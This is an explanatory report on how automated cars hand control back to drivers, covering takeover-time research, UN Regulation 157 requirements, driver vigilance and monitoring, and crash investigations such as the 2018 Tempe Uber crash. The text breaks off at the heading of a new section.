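Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects that something is blocking its lane 150 metres ahead. It will get there in 5 seconds. If it waits $t$ seconds for the driver before braking, the braking it needs to stop in time is

$$b = \frac{30^2}{2\,(150-30t)}.$$

With 400 metres, the car has 13.3 seconds, and the 150 in the formula becomes 400.

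| Wait before braking | Braking needed, obstacle at 150 m | Braking needed, obstacle at 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
| 2 s | 5.0 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 15.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 10 s | too late | 4.5 m/s² |

At 150 metres, the car should brake immediately while alerting the driver. If it waits two seconds, it will need an emergency stop instead of a firm one, and after four seconds no ordinary car could stop in time. At 400 metres, it can ask the driver to take over and wait for a response. If nobody has responded after 9.6 seconds, it can still stop by braking at 4 m/s².

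The car can also slow down while it waits for the driver. If it brakes at 1 m/s² from the moment it requests a takeover, after 10 seconds it is travelling at 20 m/s with 150 metres left. It can then stop by braking at 1.3 m/s², instead of the 4.5 m/s² it would need if it had not slowed down.

### Planned and sudden limits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the main international rules for Level 3 driving on motorways. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions. The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit on the driver's route. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

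Designers can choose the time budget for a planned limit because the car can issue its request in advance. At a sudden limit, the budget is whatever time remains when the sensors detect the problem. Better information can turn a sudden limit into a planned one. For example, roadworks are a planned limit if they appear in that morning's map update, but a sudden one if the car first detects them with its camera.

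When a sensor fails, the time available for the driver to take over depends on how long the car can keep driving safely with what still works, because the fault isn't tied to a point on the road. A car that still has two of its three radars may have plenty of time, but one whose main control computer has failed may have none unless it has a second computer.

### How long do drivers take?

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually take to be turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Other researchers measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. This is a poorer measure of readiness because the time hardly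 varies with the difficulty of the situation, which suggests that grasping the wheel is a reflex.

Liang and colleagues found no single takeover time that applies everywhere. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) of 520 takeover cases from earlier studies, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds overall and the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a simulator study of non-urgent handovers, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

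Takeovers in real test vehicles can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers. These drivers had the job of watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is watching a film would take over.

Drivers take longer to resume control in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second. Age made no significant difference in that experiment, but when Li and colleagues (2018) had drivers read during the automated drive, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61.

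The type of signal matters a little. In tests by Yoon and colleagues (2019), drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it. The gain of 0.45 seconds is less than half the standard deviation between drivers, so a better alarm won't make a slow driver respond as quickly as a fast one.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The average response time can be misleading when a car has to choose a time budget. Suppose that with one design, 99 drivers in 100 respond in 3 seconds and the other takes 20, while with a second design every driver takes 4 seconds. The first design has the better average, 3.17 seconds, but with a budget of 10 seconds it fails once in every 100 requests, while the second never fails.

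Real takeover times have this lopsided shape, with most drivers fairly quick and a minority much slower. The older drivers who were reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a standard shape for data with a long tail of slow times, the shares would be as follows.

| Time budget | Drivers who have started to act | Drivers who have started with at least 4 s left |
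|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 71% | under 0.1% |
| 7 s | 92% | 24% |
| 10 s | 98.8% | 84% |
| 13.3 s | 99.8% | 98% |

The last column is more useful, because a driver who has just touched the brake hasn't yet dealt with the hazard, and the gap to the vehicle ahead often keeps shrinking after a takeover. The 4 seconds come from an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), who compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds between the driver's response and the limit. Four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions below the rate they had set.

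These shares can replace $q$ in the decision rule. For the obstacle 150 metres away, almost no driver would be ready with enough time left, so the car can't rely on the request to prevent the crash. For the obstacle 400 metres away, 98% would be ready, which is above the 91% that the rule requires even when the car can't stop by itself. With a budget of 10 seconds, the share is below 91% but well above the 18% required when the car can still stop.

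The lognormal curve is an assumption, and it was fitted to people in an experiment who were awake, in their seats and reading. On the road, the drivers who are slowest to take over may be asleep, and the curve would give response times as long as theirs a probability near zero.

### A longer time budget changes the driver's behaviour

Engineers can't measure takeover time once and then add a safety margin, because drivers often use some of the extra time they get. When Gold and colleagues (2013) raised the time budget for taking over from 5 to 7 seconds, the average takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so the two extra seconds increased the margin by only 1.2 seconds. Wu and colleagues (2024) found averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. But Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds, with averages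 of 1.75 and 1.79 seconds.

A slower response can be better because the driver has time to look around first. A driver with little time may brake or swerve too hard. The review associates longer time budgets with steadier driving and fewer accidents, but beyond a certain point extra time adds little safety. If nothing seems wrong for a long while after the request, the driver may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

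Liang and colleagues draw this relationship as an upside-down U, with the best result at a medium time budget. They propose the curve only qualitatively and call for experiments to measure it. The location of the peak is uncertain. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable. Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

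The review recommends an adaptive budget:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}.$$

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from cabin sensors that detect, for example, whether the driver's hands are near the wheel. In the experiments the review compares, takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and the time budgets researchers recommended were an average of 6 seconds longer, which suggests that most of the budget should be buffer.

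The 6-second average is weak evidence for a best value, though. In eight of the ten experiments behind it, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. Had they tested longer budgets, the average might well have been higher. The average also includes one experiment with a recommended budget of 15 seconds and a buffer of nearly 12 seconds. Without that experiment, the average is 5.3 seconds.

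An adaptive budget works best at planned limits. A car approaching its exit can request a takeover earlier if the driver is reading. When a load falls from the lorry in front, the car may have only 5 seconds, even if it predicts that the driver needs 9. The car can also use the prediction to drive more slowly or end automated mode while the driver is unlikely to respond quickly.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

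*Regulation 157* doesn't set a time budget for every case. It requires the system to recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over, and to issue its transition demand, the UN term for a takeover request, early enough for a safe change to manual driving. For an unplanned event or a fault, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem. It then follows a timetable:

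| Time since the demand began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. Films and other distractions on its built-in displays stop. The system keeps driving and may slow down. |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and, if the car is moving, must include something that the driver can feel. |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver hasn't responded, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. |

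During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop wherever the risk is lowest. That may be a hard shoulder if the system can change lanes. Otherwise, it is the car's own lane. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the driver can't turn it on again until they restart the engine.

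For a planned event, the rules work backwards from the stop. The demand must come early enough that the car would be stationary before the event even if the driver never responded. If the car holds its speed $v$ for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it needs is

$$d = 10\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

At 30 metres per second, this distance is 412.5 metres, so an obstacle at 400 metres would be slightly too close unless the car slowed down during the wait. At 130 km/h, it is 524 metres, or 14.5 seconds of driving. The 10-second minimum therefore gives a considerably longer budget than the 7 seconds used in many experiments.

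The system remains responsible for avoiding collisions throughout the demand, so it doesn't wait 10 seconds to respond to danger. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. If avoiding a collision would take braking at 5 m/s² or more, the risk counts as imminent under the rules, and the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, in which it may brake as hard as it can or swerve. In the 150-metre example, a car that did nothing would reach this stage after two seconds, well before most drivers had touched a control.

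The other exception is a severe failure, in which case the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. The failure of one sensor doesn't normally count as severe, but the failure of an essential control unit does.

The car must also issue a transition demand when the driver stops being available, which includes leaving the seat for more than a second or undoing the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it issues a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. On the slowest schedule these rules allow, a driver who falls asleep has 30 seconds until the warning, 15 more until the demand and at least 10 more until the car starts to stop. At 30 metres per second, the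 car covers 1,650 metres in those 55 seconds.

To end a demand to take over, drivers must hold the steering wheel and either override the system with the controls or have the car confirm that they are paying attention, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Touching the wheel isn't enough, which prevents a startled driver from switching the system off by accident.

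### Newer rules

The version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 contains this timetable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), the UN's vehicle forum has since adopted amendments on engine restarts and lane changes. A more important change may come from *UN Regulation No. 185*, the general regulation on automated driving systems, which the forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

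That regulation is not yet in force in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a waiting period of about one month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

The new regulation covers much more than motorway lane keeping and applies to cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also record safety data and monitor how their vehicles perform after sale, according to UN News. These records could eventually show how long customers take to respond to a request to take over, which experiments can only estimate.

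The two regulations will overlap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the general regulation from Regulation 157, including its limits of 4 and 10 seconds. Handover in those systems would then depend on the general regulation's fallback requirements, which the forum amended shortly before adoption.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out what a handover must achieve but doesn't fix a number of seconds. The person in charge must be able to perceive the transition demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must cope safely if nobody responds. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. That immunity ends with the transition period, so someone who ignores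 a demand can become legally responsible for the car without having taken control.

### Should a car ever depend on a sudden handover?

The main argument against handing control to the driver in a sudden emergency is the lack of time. The hazard determines how long the driver has, and the estimates above suggest that 5 seconds is too short for nearly everyone who has been reading. Gold and colleagues found that even with 7 seconds, drivers had a poor picture of the traffic around them. The car, unlike the driver, already has a list of nearby objects and can brake at once.

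Another objection concerns responsibility. If a manufacturer's design gives a driver too little time to take over, the driver is blamed for failing at a task that few people could have performed. Liang and colleagues regard this as a possible breach of the duty of care, and expect legal disputes to depend on the vehicle's recorded data. They also see a risk in long time budgets. A manufacturer could say that a driver who had plenty of time was negligent, and the driver could reply that the long budgets had encouraged complacency.

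One argument for keeping sudden handovers is that stopping is also dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a driver who recognises an empty bag on the road can drive on. The driver may also be able to see when the car can't, for example when low sun blinds its camera.

A fault can also leave a car unable to drive itself safely, and how much a handover helps then depends on what has failed. If the control computer breaks down but the steering and brakes still work, a person can drive the car normally, so a sudden handover makes the most sense in this case. If the brakes fail or a tyre loses pressure, a handover solves much less, because the driver receives a damaged car at short notice. *Regulation 157* likewise treats a severe failure of the system separately from a severe failure of the vehicle.

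A sudden request for the driver to take over is often useful, but the car needs the driver to respond only if its control computer fails. A second computer that can bring the car to a stop would remove most of that need. It would cost money, and cars would sometimes stop where an alert driver would have carried on. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since an unanswered request would then lead to an inconvenient or moderately risky stop instead of a car that nobody is driving. The driver would still be useful for finishing the trip, taking over at planned limits and noticing what the sensors have missed.

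### Sharing the decision

The car may need only one piece of information from the driver rather than a full handover, such as whether the object ahead is a bag, or whether to wait behind a parked van or go around it. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that combines the driver's judgement with the car's own plan. This process can start when the driver steers or brakes unprompted, in which case the system works out what to do with that input, or when the system requests input because its plan is uncertain.

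The request depends on an uncertainty score that combines two kinds of disagreement:

$$u_t = \frac{\alpha\,\text{IntraVar}_t + \beta\,\text{InterVar}_t}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

$\text{IntraVar}_t$ measures how far apart the planner's candidate paths are at time $t$. $\text{InterVar}_t$ measures how much the average path changes from one camera frame to the next. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each measure contributes to $u_t$, and the system asks the driver to take over as soon as $u_t$ exceeds a trigger level.

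Software then turns the driver's and the car's intentions into words. For example, a very short path becomes "stop", and a half-pressed pedal becomes "moderate" braking. A vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, receives these descriptions, information about the driver's attention, and three camera images covering one second. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination, and ordinary software computes the path.

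Blending two steering commands can produce a path that matches neither the driver's intention nor the car's plan, and working with descriptions avoids this. In one scenario, an open car door blocks part of the lane and the driver steers left, towards oncoming traffic. The model infers that the driver wants to get around the door, weighs this against the car's more cautious plan and merges the two. In another, the driver brakes hard and glances left, and the model infers that the driver is giving way to an approaching fire engine. When sun glare hides the road, the model defers to the driver.

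Nguyen and colleagues tested the choice between plans in simulated scenarios with an artificial driver who was right 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The system accepted every correct plan from the driver and rejected enough wrong ones to make the right choice in 100%, 93% and 90% of cases, respectively.

For the least reliable driver, the paper reports that 80% of the accepted plans were correct, but the figure should be 71% if 25% of all plans were correct, the system accepted every correct plan, and 90% of its choices were right. With either figure, the system accepted some dangerous plans.

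The researchers also showed 40 scenarios to 38 people, who agreed with the system's plan in 92% of cases. On a more detailed question, they rated the plan as equal to or better than their own in 85.7% of responses and as unacceptable in 5.3%. The respondents were young and inexperienced, averaging 26.5 years of age and 3.3 years of driving. They judged still images and text at their own pace, so drivers whose car has just overruled their steering might react differently.

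A third test used 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and let the system request human input when uncertain. Collisions fell from 83 scenarios (46.1%) with the planner alone to 70 (38.9%) with the shared system, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. The test had no version in which the car simply followed the human input, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from combining the plans and how much from the human input itself. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the requests.

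It also gives no response time for the model. Other vision-language models have taken several seconds to answer, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 120 metres in 4 seconds. Shared decisions of this kind are much better suited to a car waiting behind an obstacle, or one with a planned choice well ahead, than to the 150-metre emergency.

Current rules also limit the idea. Under the United Nations' *Regulation 157*, the lane-keeping system switches off when the driver holds the wheel and steers firmly enough, and the car may not go straight into another mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. A system that kept weighing the driver's steering against its own plan would break this rule. The regulation does allow one form of shared control, in which the car may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would itself create an imminent risk of collision.

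## Do drivers supervise attentively and take over safely?

A driver supervising an automated car, like a checking program, misses some of the system's errors. If the system mishandles 1 hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses 1 in 10 of those, 1 hazard in 10,000 gets through. The driver's miss rate depends on how eventful the drive is, how well the system has driven so far and how many false alarms it has raised.

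### Attention falls when little happens

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, since their work on radar operators in the 1940s. According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of vigilance in partly automated driving, performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare, as they are for a driver supervising a good assistance system on a quiet motorway.

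Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment with 60 licensed drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while the drivers watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, sticking out into their lane. The drivers knew that the automation could not detect these vehicles, and they had to tell them apart from vehicles that had stopped safely.

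Drivers' accuracy at detecting hazards fell by between 7% and 21% over the drive. In the first ten minutes, the success rate was at best close to 88%, according to Rice Magazine's *attention drivers*, so drivers were already missing at least about 12% of the hazards. A driver who started at 88% and whose accuracy fell by 21% of that starting rate would miss about 30% by the end. An earlier 40-minute experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, also found that detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on.

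These drivers knew what to look for, and the simulation had to contain enough hazards to measure a success rate. On a real road, a driver may go weeks without encountering a hazard, so the true miss rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because people may be less careful in a simulation, where a collision hurts nobody.

Drivers become less attentive over time even when driving manually, but Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that automation makes the decline worse. *Boring and Demanding* suggests that giving drivers a second task related to driving may reduce the decline.

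### Trust grows until the driver stops checking

An alert driver may also decide that watching isn't worth the effort. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending 29 people a Volvo for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the car's Level 2 system on than off.

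Volvo updated the software during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. Two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, which is consistent with trust growing with experience. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start and stayed that way. The researchers had recruited this group from frequent highway drivers and could not say whether the software changes explained the differences.

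The Volvo study measured distraction but not what happens when the system fails. A small simulator experiment, *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019), tested this with adaptive cruise control that failed to respond to a stopped vehicle. The researchers scored each driver's trust at every moment of the event as 0, 1 or 2 and added up the scores. With one exception, drivers who crashed had generally trusted the system more and braked later than those who avoided a crash. With so few drivers, this result is only suggestive, and drivers who trust a system more may also differ in other ways.

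Trust also weakens the case for improving a system that still needs supervision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Suppose a manufacturer cuts the share of hazards its system mishandles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and drivers respond by missing half of those hazards instead of a tenth. The share that neither the system nor the driver handles would stay at 1 in 10,000.

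### What false alarms do to trust

Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect. In two similar experiments, *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) and *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), drivers faced eight takeover events, such as deer or roadworks ahead. One group received eight correct requests. For a second group, the second, third, fifth and sixth requests were false alarms, and for a third group, the car missed those four events. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had shown that false alarms and misses both reduce trust.

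The effect of a single false alarm is less clear. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms (38 cases) and rose after 18.5% (28 cases), a difference that chance could easily produce. Alarms that failed to sound reduced trust more than false alarms did.

Distrust of the car's driving can be useful if it makes the driver watch the road more closely. But a driver who no longer trusts the car's alarms may wait to see whether the next one is real, and lose part of the time available to take over. These experiments measured trust, so they are only indirect evidence that false alarms make people slower to respond.

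### When the car fails without warning

The takeover times in the previous section measure only how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. In a silent failure, the system makes a mistake and issues no request, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. A driver who responds to an alarm in 2.5 seconds might take far longer to notice that the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, or might never notice.

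Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who knew driver assistance systems well, and divided them among four displays projected onto the view ahead:

- no added information
- coloured boxes around every object that the system had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds
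- both the boxes and the line

Half of the drivers in each group drove by day and half by night, with six people in each combination. Each driver faced six silent failures, three with the hazard in plain view and three with it hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The car's only clue was on its display, either a missing box or a planned path that ran straight through the hazard.

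Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 trials for which the paper gives outcomes, or about 15%. With 48 drivers and six trials each, there should have been 288 trials. The odds of a takeover were about nine times as high for a visible hazard as for a hidden one, and about a fifteenth as high at night as by day.

The displays had no statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The researchers did find an indirect one. Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, against an average rating of 5.2, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. In the statistical model, the indirect effect is the product of these two links. For the boxes it is

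$$0.840 \times 0.512 = 0.43$$

on the model's scale for takeover success. It was 0.33 for the planned path and 0.21 for both together. All three were statistically significant.

For the planned path, however, the model also estimates a direct effect of −0.34, which cancels out the indirect effect. The direct estimate is very uncertain, but these results don't show that displaying the path led to more takeovers overall. Displaying the path did raise drivers' trust by 15.5 points, against an average of 45.7, and displaying the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8. All six test events were failures, so the displays increased trust in a system that kept making mistakes.

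The awareness ratings are also a weak point because drivers gave them after each event, when someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well feel more aware than someone who had hit one. The study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Its discussion also describes drivers as more aware at night, but in the results their ratings were 0.25 points lower at night.

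All the drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then encountered six in one session, so customers who have never seen one would probably miss more than 15% of them.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-documented silent failure is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, mentioned earlier for its one-second braking delay. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat of a modified Volvo and had to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. At 9:58 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 72 km/h. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

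| Time before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | The label changed to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
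| 1.5 s | The label changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an emergency and held back braking, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | | Turned the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

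The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object. The conditions for an alert were not met until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber's one-second delay postponed the alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help.

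The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one 26.5-second glance during an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and probably would have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little about that risk. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the board found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Volvo's radar could interfere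 with Uber's. The board listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing factors.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two employees in each car and a top speed of 40 km/h. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the point of impact. These changes improved both the driving system and the supervision, so the car depended less on one person's attention.

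### A second trigger, aimed at the driver

Uber's chime is an example of driver monitoring, which scores the driver instead of the plan. The score may be the time since the driver last looked at the road, or the force of their hands on the steering wheel. When the score crosses a set level, the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, it may slow down or switch the assistance off. This trigger also has misses and false alarms, and engineers face the same trade-off when they set the level.

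Two crashes in 2024 show how such a monitor can fail. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving in BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 mode, hit stationary vehicles on a highway at night. Three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) explains that above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the car might otherwise brake for a sign or a bridge, but it left drivers to respond to stationary vehicles themselves. Both cars were going faster than 105 km/h, and neither braked automatically.

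Ford's monitor uses a camera on the steering column. It warns drivers after they look away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, but looking back for only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore avoid warnings indefinitely by glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds after every stretch of almost 5 seconds looking away, with their eyes on the road about 4% of the time.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver's last 5 seconds went like this:

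| Looking at | Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seconds** | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, but never for more than 1.6 seconds at a time. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had detected some of his distraction earlier and warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but the warnings didn't keep his eyes on the road.

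In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for the last 5 seconds before the crash. An image from 2 seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When the investigators had another driver look at a phone held there, the monitor recorded him as looking at the road. The driver in the crash was also impaired by alcohol, which the monitor can't detect. Shepardson of Reuters reports that Ford pointed this out in its response and said it would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

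Other rules would catch more inattention. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn after a single look away of 3 seconds, or after 10 seconds of looking away within any 30. A reset takes 2 seconds of looking at the road. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would probably have exceeded the 10-second limit. But if a 2-second look clears the whole count, a driver could still spend about 80% of the time looking elsewhere. A stricter rule would also give more warnings to drivers checking their mirrors or looking for an exit.

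### Does monitoring keep people attentive?

Monitoring clearly changes what drivers do, but there is weaker evidence that it keeps them attentive. In a second study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 14 people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. The drivers set off 3,858 warnings over about 19,000 kilometres, or about one every 5 kilometres.

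Drivers usually responded to warnings within about 3 seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalation fell by 64%, but the rate of first warnings rose by 26%. Drivers also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the warnings. They had learned to do what the sensor checked for. IIHS concluded that escalating warnings are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to turn that change into attention.

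About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. These were false alarms if the monitor is only meant to detect hands, but we can't tell from the wheel alone whether the driver was paying attention, because a person can hold it while reading a message.

Camera systems avoid this problem, but there is little recent evidence on them. NTSB's 2026 report describes Ford's use of a camera as an improvement on relying on the steering wheel alone, then lists the camera system's failures in both crashes. Two crashes can show that a monitor has gaps, but not how often it works. The report also cites 2025 field research in which drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving when they used newer systems that could steer for longer without help than when they used the same manufacturer's older systems.

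In 2025, IIHS published a survey of Subaru owners about a camera that watches the driver even when no automation is on. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that manufacturers may find it fairly easy to win drivers over. A survey can measure whether drivers accept the system, but not whether they pay attention. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* points out that the drivers who get the most alerts are probably those who would benefit most. They also have the strongest reason to find the system annoying, so acceptance does matter.

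The European Union began requiring distraction warnings in new models in 2024 and extended the rule to all new vehicles in July 2026. The United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the 2026 report came out. The board asked the country's road safety regulator to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and detect when a driver is looking at a phone instead of the road.

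Engineers can also try to keep drivers involved instead of warning them afterwards. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Their owners were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These are survey answers, however, and careful drivers may already prefer such cars.

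### Taking over quickly and taking over well

Most takeover experiments measure how quickly the driver first acts, but a fast action can be the wrong one. Just before the Philadelphia crash, the driver of another car swerved around the same stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers.

The 15% miss rate in Wang and colleagues' study of silent failures leaves out late takeovers that could have ended in a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough, and the researchers counted this as a successful takeover. On average, it happened 1.1 seconds before the collision would have occurred. If the obstacle is stationary and the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², 1.1 seconds is enough to stop from up to 63 km/h. With 0.5 seconds left, the limit is 29 km/h. In real driving, the gap to a vehicle ahead often keeps shrinking after the driver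 takes over.

Another part of taking over well is choosing the right action. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied drivers who received advice from the car, such as to avoid another vehicle. They first asked 315 people to rate the gain or loss from following or ignoring advice on a 21-point scale. They then calculated the value of a driver's choice as

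$$p\,G_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the advice is right, and the two $G$ terms are the ratings of that choice when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose the car advises a swerve, and its advice is right 80% of the time. Following the advice is worth 8 if it is right and −3 if it is wrong, while ignoring it is worth −10 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. On average, following it is worth 5.8 and ignoring it −7.6.

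In simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds came close to the best choice by this measure. Drivers with less time tended to avoid the collision whatever the car advised. The researchers treat this as less rational, but it may be a sensible habit. In the example, swerving is the better choice as long as the advice is right more than 22% of the time, so a hurried driver loses little by always swerving. The measure depends on how people value outcomes, so a high value doesn't prove that the choice was safe.

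Warnings based on this measure seemed to improve decisions, but the researchers tested them on only eight people, with a further pilot of four.

### The failures that drivers prevent

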